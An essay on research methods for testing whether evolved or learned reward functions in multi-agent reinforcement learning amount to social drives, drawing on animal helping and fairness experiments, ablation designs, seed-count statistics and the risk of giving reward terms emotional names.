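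The first row still covers two motives. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that their rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Giving the agent an easy way to go out of sight would separate these motives, as letting students leave early did for Batson.

Who is in the tube also matters. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar one. After living with one member of the unfamiliar strain, rats freed strangers of that strain too. A test that used only cagemates would have missed this. The published peer review of the study in eLife raises another possibility, that rats open the door for the chance to play or fight, since they will work for either. In a simulation, the researcher could remove play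 and fighting and see whether the agents still open the door.

### Monkeys that refuse unequal pay

Researchers studying fairness in animals have had a similar dispute. In *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys exchange tokens for food beside a partner. The monkeys completed about 95% of exchanges when both got cucumber, about 60% when the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and about 20% when the partner got the grape without handing over a token. In the failed exchanges, the monkeys kept the token or refused the cucumber.

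The main rival explanation is that a monkey turns down cucumber when it can see something better, whether or not another monkey gets it. Brosnan and de Waal included a control in which they put the grapes in an empty cage next door. The psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys often refused in this condition too. Brosnan and de Waal replied that, over a session, refusals became less common with the empty cage but more common with a partner.

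Roma and colleagues (2006) suggested that the disappointment could also come from the monkey's own past. In their experiment, a history of receiving grapes explained refusals better than what the neighbour was getting. Engelmann and colleagues (2017) tested a third possibility with chimpanzees, that the animals are disappointed in the person handing out the food. Either a person or a machine handed it out, with or without a partner present. The chimpanzees refused more often when a person did so, but a partner's presence made no such difference. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees were disappointed in the person.

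The meta-analysis by Ritov and colleagues used the original data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no evidence of inequity aversion in animals. With that much data, it would probably have detected a strong, widespread aversion. It is less informative about any one species, or about reactions other than refusing food.

The task itself also has a problem, because the Fehr–Schmidt formula never predicts a refusal in it. If cucumber is worth 1 and a grape 3, taking the cucumber gives the monkey 1 − 2α and refusing it gives −3α, since the partner keeps the grape either way. Taking it is better by 1 + α, so the more a monkey dislikes being behind, the more reason it has to accept. Refusals would need another explanation, such as protest at the person handing out the food. A better test for an agent would let it give up some of its own reward to reduce the partner's share, as a responder does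 in the ultimatum game. The controls should send the same food to an empty square and vary how well the agent was fed beforehand.

### Knowing a partner's state and being rewarded for it

Simulated agents let researchers separate information about another individual from a motive to help it, which usually go together in animals. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated them in a task based on experiments in which capuchins shared food through a mesh. Only one of two agents, the Possessor, can reach the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

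The Possessor's reward is proportional to the fall in a quantity *D*, which measures how far its body is from the desired state. *D* is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In two of the four conditions, the researchers coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's *D* to the Possessor's:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Feeding a hungry Partner then lowers *D* by about 1.5, and eating when hungry lowers it by about 2.9. The researchers also varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy, and ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

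When the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy but there was no coupling, it rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short, as they did with neither observation nor coupling. With coupling, both agents survived for long periods whether or not the Possessor could observe the Partner. The Possessor passed food often and somewhat indiscriminately with coupling alone, but with observation as well, it passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry. The same pattern appeared in two larger environments where agents had to carry the food.

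Coupling changes which policies are best. Its reward for reducing *D* resembles potential shaping, which would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but shaping would discount the later value of *D* and this reward does not. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, the difference is a penalty of 1% of *D* at every step, before scaling.

The Possessor could have had a selfish reason to share, because its own life ends with the episode if the Partner starves. The uncoupled conditions show that this reason was not enough to produce sharing here, where the reward included nothing for survival itself. In a simulation that gave a reward of 1 for every step survived, a purely selfish agent might well feed its partner. To rule out that motive, a researcher would need a version in which the partner's death does not end the episode.

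Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to infer the Partner's state. Each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed network shared by both agents computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to decode its own expression and then used the same decoder on the Partner's. In a small grid world, coupling through the trained decoder kept both agents alive for 2,147 steps on average, compared with 356 when the Possessor observed the expression without coupling. Coupling through an untrained decoder still gave 1,628 steps, with wide variation between runs. Long survival is therefore poor evidence that an agent's reward tracks its partner's state accurately.

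Yoshida and Man coupled the agent's reward to its partner's welfare by hand, so their experiment doesn't show that a search would find this coupling. It does show that testing a claim of empathy requires comparing the agent with an otherwise identical one that has the same information but gets no reward for its partner's welfare.

### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that never received one another's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it observed and did. It then applied that model to the others' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place, and used these estimates in an ordinary social term such as inequity aversion.

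In the game Escape Room, five agents can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing at it gets 10. The best possible group total is 17, with three agents pulling and two leaving. Selfish agents earned a total of about zero. Agents with access to the true rewards reached 17, and so did inequity-averse agents that used estimates of the rewards and of what each agent would earn later.

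These agents do have a social motive, so the result isn't an example of selfish cooperation. It shows that we can't tell from cooperation whether a reward function responds to what others actually experience or to what the agent would experience in their place. The two differ when agents have different tastes. Mohamed and colleagues created such a difference in Cleanup by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Neither kind of agent took the difference into account when dividing the apples, and in both cases the two agents with the stronger taste ended up with about twice the return. Behaviour did not distinguish the two kinds of reward function, so a researcher would have to test the reward function directly, by raising the partner's true reward while leaving its visible behaviour unchanged.

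The control described earlier gives a stronger reason not to treat high Nash welfare as a sign of concern for others. Mohamed and colleagues scored groups by this measure, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls towards zero if any agent gets almost nothing. Agents in the control got a bonus for their own recent rewards and had no information about anyone else's. In Harvest, they scored 42, higher than agents with any of the social rewards tested, while agents without the bonus scored 30.

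### People and agents in the same game

A good test of whether a learned reward resembles a *human* drive puts people and agents in the same task and changes the same thing for both. The Cleanup experiment by Hughes and colleagues is a good example. Each group of five people played 14 rounds. In seven, players had different colours and could see how much everyone had cleaned. In the other seven, the other players all looked alike and each player saw only their own contribution. Half the groups started with the first version and half with the second. The researchers then trained 120 agents for each condition, using the earlier penalties for uneven cleaning as a reputation term, and sorted them into groups of five.

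Among both people and agents, identifiable groups cleaned more than anonymous groups, took turns at the river more often, and divided it into territories less. In both cases, earnings were higher in groups that took turns more often.

The rise in cleaning is the weaker part of the match. To make agents anonymous, Hughes and colleagues added heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned, which the reputation term also uses, so a large effect on cleaning was likely. The turn-taking is more impressive because nothing in the reward formula refers to turns.

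Hughes and colleagues argue that a motive to match others' cleaning, like inequity aversion, would not respond to anonymity, though they do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation. The matching motive deserves a further test because the anonymous version hid the player's own cleaning and also removed most of the information a player would need to match others. A new version could show players how much others contribute while keeping their own contributions hidden. Players who care about reputation should then clean less, while players who match others should keep cleaning.

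A researcher could test a searched reward function the same way, by training agents on it in both versions of the game and comparing the changes with the human ones, including changes that the search never selected for. Hughes and colleagues gave people longer rounds, faster apple growth and faster pollution than the agents had, to allow for human reaction times, then checked that both versions were still social dilemmas. Because of these differences, the direction of a change is a better basis for comparison than its size.

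### Removing and replacing the social term

The experiments above mostly change the agent's situation. A researcher can also change the reward function to see how behaviour changes. The nearest equivalent in animals is giving them a drug. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave midazolam, which reduces anxiety, to rats that could free a cagemate trapped in a tube. Treated rats freed cagemates less than untreated rats did, but still readily opened the tube for chocolate, so the drug had not stopped them from learning to open it.

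The researchers concluded that rats need an emotional reaction to another rat's distress in order to help. But drugs of this kind may also weaken the brain's oxytocin signals, which could reduce a rat's interest in company. The chocolate control doesn't rule this out, because it involved no other rat. A calm rat behind the door would have been a better control. With an artificial agent, the researcher can remove one term from the reward function and leave everything else unchanged.

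The test needs several groups of new agents, each living as long as agents did during the search:

1. Agents with the complete learned reward.
2. Agents with the learned reward, but with the neighbour's data scrambled before it reaches the reward network.
3. Agents with their own task reward plus the drive formula.
4. Agents with their own task reward plus the strongest rival formula.
5. Agents with their own task reward alone.

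The researcher scrambles the data by replacing the neighbour's current state with states recorded at random moments in other lives, so the network receives realistic values unrelated to the neighbour in front of the agent. Setting the inputs to zero is riskier, since the network may treat zero as a sign that the neighbour is starving. The policy must still receive the neighbour's true state, as it did in Yoshida and Man's observation condition. Otherwise the agent might stop helping because it can no longer detect that the neighbour needs help.

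A drive formula with the right shape may have no effect if it is ten times too weak, so the researcher should start it at the same average size as the network's social term and try several sizes on either side. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should also give both formulas the same number of attempts.

Suppose average fitness is 100 with the complete reward, 60 with its social inputs scrambled, 92 with an inequity aversion formula, 90 with a sympathy formula and 58 with the task reward alone. Scrambling the social inputs lowers fitness by 40 points, so they clearly matter. The inequity aversion formula restores 32 of those points, or 80%, and the sympathy formula restores 75%. That difference is too small to identify the motive. The researcher should then put all the agents with partners that always defect. If the agents with the learned reward stop helping, as the inequity-averse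 ones do, while the sympathetic ones continue, sympathy becomes a poor explanation even though it restored nearly as much fitness. The missing 20% could come from shaping that helps agents learn, which the test with canonical rewards in the previous section can check.

If scrambling changes nothing, the social term may be inert, or the agents may have learned to help for another reason, such as getting favours in return. Repeating the comparison with partners that never return favours would distinguish these explanations.

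The test must include new agents trained without the reward for helping, because agents already trained with it may keep helping out of habit after it is removed. The rats that had learned to open the door likewise took some time to stop when the tube was empty. Removing the reward from some trained agents is still useful, since a gradual decline in helping would show that the reward had been maintaining it.

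The result also depends on how many agents lose the term. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a group of agents with *w* = 0.5 all cooperate and get 2 each per round. If one agent loses the term, it defects and gets 3, so the term seems to lower its payoff by 1. If they all lose it, they all defect and get 0, so the term seems to raise each agent's payoff by 2. To explain why a search kept the term, the researcher should change the reward function for one agent if the search scored individuals, and for the whole group if it scored groups.

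## Repeating the search across seeds and environments

The tests so far examine one reward function, found by one search in one world. A new seed changes the initial reward functions, the mutations and the places where food appears. The effects of an early accident can also spread through a whole population. To claim that evolution *tends* to produce a social drive, a researcher has to repeat the search with new seeds, and then in different worlds. Training new learners on a finished reward function, as Zheng and colleagues did, repeats only the learning, not the search.

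Two evolutionary simulations by the same pair of researchers show how much the results can vary. The earlier, simpler simulation had no social rewards.

### Food, movement and poison

In their 2024 study, Kanagawa and Doya gave each agent a reward function with two weights, one on the food it ate and one on the effort of moving. Each newborn inherited slightly altered copies of its parent's weights but learned its behaviour from scratch. They ran the simulation with five random seeds for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations.

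The weight on food became clearly positive in all five runs. The weight on movement differed between seeds, which is the split mentioned earlier. It was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. The researchers suggest that a reward for moving gets newborns exploring before they have found any food. Averaging the runs would hide this split. If the weight were −0.5 in three runs and 5 in two, the average would be 1.7, a value that no population had.

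The results also depended on the layout of the food. When the food moved periodically from one corner of the arena to the next, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. When the food clustered in the centre, almost nothing evolved, probably because the food was so easy to find that the reward function made little difference.

Two versions of the experiment added a second kind of food. In one, the added food supplied a fifth of the normal energy, and the weight on it ranged from negative to positive. In the other, the added food was poisonous and drained energy, yet the weight on eating it was positive in most seeds. The weight on normal food stayed strongly positive in both versions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the most important reward is stable while less important ones can vary widely. In most simulated worlds, the sight of a neighbour matters less to survival than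 food does, so social weights are probably among the unstable ones.

Some of this spread may have nothing to do with selection. Kanagawa and Doya also let the two weights mutate at random with no births or deaths. The weights stayed near zero at first and then spread towards the four corners of the permitted range. Every search needs this kind of comparison, because unguided mutation can also produce large weights with opposite signs in different seeds.

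### Prey that value seeing each other

In 2025 the same researchers published a simulation of prey and predators. Each agent inherits four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and learns from scratch during its life. A negative weight on seeing predators works like fear. For prey, a positive weight on seeing other prey works like sociability. The researchers ran the simulation with five random seeds, for 10.24 million steps each.

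Prey usually came to value seeing each other, but in two seeds they also came to value seeing predators. In one run, two lineages with different rewards coexisted, one that grouped together and one that fled. Averaging the weights of all individuals alive at the end of that run would describe neither lineage, so a researcher should plot the individuals and trace their ancestry, as the two researchers did.

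The researchers suggest that prey may have benefited from a seemingly absurd reward for seeing predators, because predators chasing prey could guide them towards food. The researchers also tested a world in which the predators' rewards could not evolve, which left the predators bad at hunting. In that world, prey with a stronger positive weight on seeing predators had fewer children, and the weight was more often negative.

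Predators with wider mouths, which catch prey more easily, also raised both fear and sociability. Scarcer food made the social weight more negative. The weight on seeing other prey also became negative when predators had the smallest mouths. The researchers point to easier reproduction in sparse areas as the reason, rather than a taste for solitude. In their 2024 simulation, a birth succeeded only if there was an empty spot near the parent, so the rule for placing newborns can determine whether a population looks sociable.

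### Agents that seem to like pitfalls

The researchers also replaced the predators with pitfalls that harmed any agent that ran into them. The weight on seeing a pitfall was positive in all five runs in which the population survived, although one would expect fear of pitfalls to evolve.

In the first version of the study, agents with a higher weight on seeing pitfalls had more offspring, even though pitfalls caused more than 80% of deaths. This was probably because there was more food near the pitfalls. Agents crowded into the areas without pitfalls and ate the food there, leaving the food near the pitfalls uneaten.

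In all five runs, the reward function rewarded agents for seeing pitfalls. It had a weight for eating food but none for seeing it, so rewarding the sight of pitfalls was one of the few ways it could draw agents to places where food was plentiful. The agreement across runs is therefore weak evidence that the agents evolved to enjoy danger, as the weights would suggest if read as likes and dislikes.

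The same problem affects the social weights. A positive weight on seeing other prey may reflect safety in numbers, or other prey may simply tend to be where the food is. Repeating the search in a changed environment can help separate these explanations. For pitfalls, the experimenter could clear away uneaten food and regrow it elsewhere, so that none collects around them. For other prey, the experimenter could place food so that their presence does not predict where it is. If the weight disappears, it probably served as a guide to food.

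Running more seeds in the original world would not reveal the mistake. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) gives a parallel from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent with memory outperformed one without it by 25 percentage points in a small grid world, and in a pilot it had been ahead on every seed. But a memory-free agent of the same size came within 3.3 points when it also received the number of steps since the episode began, so most of the gap, though real and repeatable, came from knowing how many steps had passed.

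### How the headline changed

The first version of the predator study concluded that valuing one's own kind was more important to prey than fear and evolved first. The evidence came from the family trees, in which almost all the lineages with a negative weight on predators had a positive weight on other prey, and many descended from ancestors with positive weights on both.

The first finding listed in the revised version's abstract is that fear of predators often evolved. The abstract also reports that in some cases prey instead came to value both predators and each other. It doesn't claim that sociability comes before fear. It does report the effect of food supply, which the first version's conclusions did not mention.

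The pitfalls also killed most of the agents in the first version, whereas the revised abstract describes their damage as non-lethal. Fear of pitfalls did not evolve in either version, so that finding held despite a substantial change to the environment.

Even in the first version, the finding that sociability evolves before fear depended on the predators' rewards also being able to evolve. When those rewards were fixed, prey lineages moved straight to fear combined with a *negative* weight on each other. The finding therefore does not establish a general pattern in social drives.

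According to the revised abstract, the pitfall result suggests that active hunting played an important role in the evolution of fear. That may be right, but a pitfall, unlike a predator, stays still and has food build up around it. Testing a stationary predator in a world where food did not build up would help separate the effects of these two differences.

### How many seeds

Five seeds are enough to show that results vary, but too few to measure how often each outcome occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seeds, split into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), even though there was no real difference between them.

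The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. To estimate how often a drive evolves, the researcher can count the runs that show it and calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a range for the probability that a new run would show it. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this interval for an outcome that occurred in all 50 seeds. The other rows below apply the same formula to smaller experiments.

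| Runs showing the outcome | 95% interval for a new run |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |

The first row shows the number of seeds in which prey came to value seeing predators, an outcome that could be rare or typical. The second row shows the pitfall result. Even if all five runs agree, further runs could still produce a different outcome two times in five.

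A small experiment can also miss an outcome altogether. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure, which would make the algorithm look reliable. If a search produces spite in 20% of seeds, five seeds have about a one-in-three chance of missing it, and it takes 14 seeds to bring that chance below 5%. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when outcomes are very uneven.

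*CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, offers some support for smaller experiments. Averaged over its tasks, the uncertainty in the mean result fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and more seeds helped little on most tasks. But a mean describes the results poorly when outcomes fall into two groups.

To compare the average social weight in two worlds, the researcher needs to know how much it varies between seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds, followed by a calculation of how many more are necessary. If the weight has a standard deviation *s* between seeds, and the smallest difference worth detecting is Δ, the usual approximation for two separate groups is

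$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs in each world. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level. With *s* = 2, detecting a difference of 1 takes about 63 runs per world, while a difference of 2 takes 16. The formula assumes that outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, so it is unsafe when the pilot shows two clusters.

Results from repeated runs often do not follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. About two-thirds of the distributions of results departed significantly from a bell curve. On one task, 30% of runs failed completely, yet all of them fell outside the range of one standard deviation around the mean. The simplest remedy is to plot a dot for every run, adding the 5th, 50th and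 95th percentiles if there are many runs.

Recording the weight itself is also better than recording a yes-or-no verdict such as "sociable". In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, about ten seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates. Detecting the same gap with a verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would have taken about a hundred seeds, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from randomness in the evaluation. A weight read directly from a reward function has no such randomness, while a verdict based on a few episodes of behaviour may have a lot.

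Finally, the sample size is the number of runs. Kanagawa and Doya plotted the last 5,000 agents of each run. But all the agents in a run share a history, and many share recent ancestors, so 25,000 agents from five runs count as five repetitions of evolution.

A reasonable plan is to run ten seeds as a pilot and at least 20 or 30 in the main world, and to use the pilot results to choose the number for each of the other worlds. Each run of the 2024 simulation took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Thirty seeds in each of six similar worlds would take about 2,000 processor-hours, which is substantial but feasible for many laboratories.

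### Which features of the world to vary

The most useful changes are those that could produce the same weight for a reason unrelated to the proposed drive. The two simulations suggest several:

- **Food:** how much there is, and whether it collects near neighbours or dangers.
- **Danger:** how well predators hunt, and whether the threat moves.
- **Birth:** whether newborns need empty space, and how close to their parents they start life. The second also affects how often relatives meet.
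- **Cost of living:** how much energy agents use when moving and when resting.
- **Senses:** what agents can perceive. Prey in the predator study could see only ahead, which made a reward for seeing predators less useful against attacks from behind.

Changing one feature at a time shows what each does, but a few combinations are also worth running because one feature's effect can depend on another. Strong predators, for example, might favour grouping only when food is plentiful. The researcher should also compare the differences between worlds with the differences between seeds in the same world. If two seeds in one world differ as much as two worlds do, there is little evidence that the change of world mattered. This is a problem for any comparison of Wang and colleagues' networks for Cleanup and Harvest, because the published weights alone cannot show whether the networks differ because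 of the game or by chance.

Holding some worlds back also helps. Reveron-Fonseca tested the final agents on 64 maps that no run had used, and opened those maps only after settling on the analysis. A researcher studying social drives could hold back four or five worlds and write down the expected sign of the social weight in each before searching there.

### Runs that die out

In a simulation with births and deaths, some populations go extinct. Kanagawa and Doya measured how often in their 2024 study, using ten seeds per setting and about a million steps:

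| Change from the chosen setting | Runs that died out |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 |
| Resting uses 1.5 times as much energy | 3 of 10 |
| Resting uses twice as much energy | 9 of 10 |
| Movement uses 1.5 times as much energy | 5 of 10 |
| Movement uses twice as much energy | 10 of 10 |

Choosing the gentler setting so that evolution could continue was sensible, but it restricts the conclusions to fairly mild worlds. If cooperation matters most when survival is difficult, the search may not cover the conditions that favour it.

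Researchers should report extinct runs along with the survivors. Suppose a researcher starts ten runs, five die out, and the social weight is positive in all five survivors. The rate among survivors is 100%, with an interval of 57% to 100%. But only half of the ten runs ended with a living population that had the drive, with an interval of 24% to 76%. If the researcher replaced each extinct run with a new seed until five survived, without reporting it, readers would see only the first figure.

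The first figure describes only populations that survived, which arguably makes it the better comparison for human drives, since every human ancestor belonged to a population that survived. The second measures how often the search produces a living population with the drive. A report should give both, along with the time of each extinction and the average weights shortly before it. If the extinct populations had the same social weight as the survivors, we learn little about the drive from their extinction. If their social weights mostly had the opposite sign, the drive may have helped the other populations survive.

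Patterson and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning researchers can't easily justify excluding failed runs. Researchers who study animal learning commonly exclude animals that perform badly because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but reinforcement learning has no equivalent knowledge.

### What would count as a general drive

The results of all these searches could support claims of quite different strength:

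| Pattern across runs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Same sign in nearly every run in every world, including worlds where neighbours do not predict food | A general drive, within the range of worlds tested |
| Same sign in nearly every run of one kind of world, with a different result elsewhere | A drive that evolves under conditions the claim should name |
| Both signs in the same world, with more structure than unguided mutation produces | A drive that can evolve, with chance helping to decide whether it does |
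| The same spread as unguided mutation | No evidence that selection favoured the drive |

The predator study's sociability result best fits the second row, because the social weight changed with the predators and the food supply. Five seeds are too few to estimate how much chance contributed.

Variation between environments does not by itself rule out a match, because human drives can vary with the environment too. A reward that changes from world to world might therefore match people better than one that never changes. Inequity aversion gives this idea some support. Ritov and colleagues note that aversion to getting less than others has appeared in every culture studied so far. Aversion to getting more than others, however, varied between the seven societies described earlier. In *A focus on fairness*, Warneken speculated that some societies push children towards this second aversion early,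 while elsewhere it might emerge when adults take part in more economic exchanges.

But variation across simulations is only comparable to variation across human societies if it is of the same kind. If Warneken is right, children in different societies may start with the same innate rewards and learn different habits, whereas in the simulations the inherited weights differ. For a closer comparison, researchers could raise agents with one evolved reward function in several worlds, without further evolution, and see whether their behaviour varies as people's does.

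The direction of the variation should match as well. A researcher who says simulated sociability resembles human sociability should state beforehand which conditions strengthen the human drive, then check whether the same conditions strengthen the simulated one. If scarce food makes simulated agents avoid each other but brings people together, that is evidence against the match. Without such a prediction, the researcher could count any pattern as humanlike.

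Differences between seeds in the same world need a separate explanation, because the environment doesn't vary. Human evolution happened only once, so nobody knows whether a second run from the same start would have produced the same drives. A social weight that appears in two seeds out of five could still closely resemble a human drive. That result would show that such a drive can evolve in that world, but not whether people have theirs because evolution strongly favoured it or partly by luck.

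## Guarding against reading human motives into reward shapes

Repeated searches can show that a weight is consistently positive, but a person has to decide what to call it. The agents that seemed to like pitfalls and the evolved networks that could be read as fair show how easy it is to choose the wrong name. People see motives in almost anything that moves. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one described it mostly in geometrical terms, and nearly everyone else told a story about people. A list of weights is less vivid than a film, but the person interpreting it has often spent months hoping to find a social drive.

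### Matching learning signals to emotions

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, summarise work in which they evolved reward functions and compared them with appraisal theory, which holds that human emotions arise when people evaluate how an event affects them. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give anger as an example: a person judges that an event harms their goals, holds someone responsible, and feels some power to respond.

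The agents hunted prey in small grid worlds and could perceive only part of what they needed to know. Their fitness was the amount of prey they caught. The researchers searched for reward formulas with genetic programming, which evolves formulas by altering and swapping their parts. Those parts included how often the agent had visited a state, the value it had learned for an action, and its estimated distance from a goal. They then distilled the best formulas into five simpler signals. Weighted sums of these signals could rebuild the original formulas with similar fitness.

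To see whether the five signals were useful elsewhere, the researchers built larger worlds based on Pac-Man and tried many weighted sums of the signals. The signals guided agents better than the game's own reward did.

The three researchers used emotion theory only in the last step, after finding the signals. They themselves compared the information in each signal with the evaluations that people make, using five "major appraisal dimensions" from the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Klaus Scherer: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and social dimensions. Their criterion was whether a signal's dynamics and properties "can be related to" human appraisals, and they concluded that the signals met it. The 2016 summary contains no mention of independent raters and no rule for rejecting a match.

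A signal could have matched nothing on the list, but the dimensions are so broad that this was unlikely. The last column below gives some readings of each signal that seem defensible. They are illustrations, not the researchers' own assignments.

| Signal | What it measures | Counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning | Dimensions it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Estimated task reward for an action | Task reward | Intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases |
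| Value | Estimated long-term worth of an action | Action value | Motivational bases, intrinsic pleasantness |
| Advantage | How good an action is compared with the best one | Advantage function | Motivational bases, power and coping |
| Predictability | Probability that an action leads to a particular state | Learned model of the world | Novelty, power and coping |
| Novelty | How unfamiliar a state is, with a negative sign | Exploration bonus | Novelty, power and coping |

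With two acceptable readings for each signal, 32 different assignments would count as success. The last row has a precedent. Moerland and colleagues report that in 2011 Sequeira and colleagues used a single count of visits to a state for two appraisals, treating a low count as novelty and a high count as control.

Broad categories also make chance matches common. Suppose a meaningless signal has an 80% chance of resembling at least one of the five dimensions. Five such signals would then all match about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

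The comparison also covered only the information in each signal, not how the signal affects reward. An agent whose reward includes the novelty signal may seek new places or avoid them, depending on the sign of the weight, so a match in information is weaker than a match in function.

### What one agent alone can show about social appraisal

A social signal could not have emerged in the foraging worlds, because each held a single learning agent and its reward formula had no information about a companion's condition. The Pac-Man worlds could not test for one either, because the researchers built every reward there from the five signals they already had.

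For social rewards, the researchers referred to their earlier study, *Emerging Social Awareness*, in which Sequeira, Melo and colleagues placed two agents in a world with limited food. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of three parts. The first was 1 when the agent was full and −0.15 when it was hungry. The other two applied only when the agent was at the food and had been the last to eat. The "internal" social signal was 1 if the agent left the food alone and −1 if it ate. The "external" signal had the same values but also required the other agent to be on the same square and trying to eat.

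The search adjusted only the three weights, using the agents' combined fitness as the score. It found social weights that made the pair more successful. But each weight had to lie between 0 and 1, so the search could remove a social signal's effect but not reverse it, and it could not produce an agent that was rewarded for taking the other's turn.

Sequeira and colleagues interpreted the external signal as acceptance by the other agent, although the other agent only tries to eat. They interpreted the internal signal as satisfaction from altruism, although an agent alone at the food receives it too. "Bonus for skipping a turn" describes both formulas more accurately. The researchers said they were not claiming biological plausibility, and that any cooperation did not come from explicit concern for others' welfare. Still, the social meaning came from the design, and the search only determined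 how much of it to keep.

### Are these just learning heuristics?

Moerland and colleagues point out that appraisal features overlap heavily with the features researchers already use for intrinsic motivation, and resemble general-purpose heuristics from planning research. For example, reinforcement learning researchers call a reward for novelty "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Moerland and colleagues welcome the overlap as a chance for the fields to exchange ideas, but it also invites the objection that the five signals restate standard learning heuristics and need no connection with emotion.

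The search method strengthens this objection. The agents' learning algorithm already modeled the world and estimated the value of actions, and the evolving formulas could use such quantities. Whatever is true about emotions, a search over combinations of learning quantities will probably return useful ones.

Sequeira and colleagues can reasonably reply that they did not use appraisal theory to choose the signals, and that the signals worked in worlds other than those in which they evolved. They also consider it an advantage that four of the five signals use information common to most learning algorithms, because this makes the signals applicable to many tasks. One could add that if emotions evolved to help animals with limited perception make decisions, appraisals should resemble good learning heuristics, so the theory predicts the overlap.

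This reply supports the modest claim that appraisal-like information is useful to a limited learner. It doesn't show that the search found emotion, because a theory of exploration that doesn't involve emotion predicts much the same signals. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a case where they predict different results.

In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens proposes benchmarks for this purpose. Each would specify a learning task, the emotional phenomenon that should appear in it, and changes to the task that have well-known effects on that phenomenon in people or animals. For instance, a signal labeled fear should fade when the danger stops coming. Researchers would agree in advance to accept a result that went against the label. A signal labeled attachment could be tested against the known effects of separation and reunion. When Moerland and colleagues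 surveyed 52 papers, they found no test scenario that another group had reproduced.

### What a name adds

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised programmers for naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and called such names wishful mnemonics. Someone who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to prove, and may mislead themselves most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the criticism to benchmarks that researchers name after the skill they hope to test. A test called "the empathy task" would have this fault if an agent could pass it by learning that neighbours it feeds will return the favour.

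A name can also hide disagreement about what it refers to. Broekens compares two measures of an agent's control over its situation. One is the difference in value between the current situation and the next, which represents how completely the agent has learned its world. The other is the difference in value between the best and worst available next situations, which represents freedom of choice. Suppose the current situation and every possible next one have a value of 5. Both differences are then zero, which suggests high control on the first measure, because the agent seems to have learned its world thoroughly, but means no control on the second, because the agent's choice doesn't change the value of its next situation. Broekens considers the two measures equally plausible. Moerland and colleagues list others, including the absence of obstacles and the ratio of successes to failures.

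Once a term has a human name, people may assume it has properties that its formula lacks. In some economic models, the α and β of the Fehr–Schmidt formula are called "envy" and "guilt". *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) discusses a model with terms of these names. It treats envy as a mixture of sadness and anger, and guilt as a mixture of joy and fear, then relates both to general dimensions of human feeling. That may be sound psychology, but nothing in the formula corresponds to joy or fear.

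Waiting until after training to choose a name helps only a little. Moerland and colleagues describe a robot navigation system by Williams and colleagues (2015) with two units that learned to adjust how the robot moved. One responded positively to progress and control and negatively to pain and uncertainty, and it made the robot go faster. The other responded to pain and novelty and made the robot go slower. The researchers then named them "happy" and "fear". Because they had trained the units for usefulness, the names could not have influenced the result. But "confidence" and "caution" would fit at least as well, and the experiment provided no evidence for one pair over the other.

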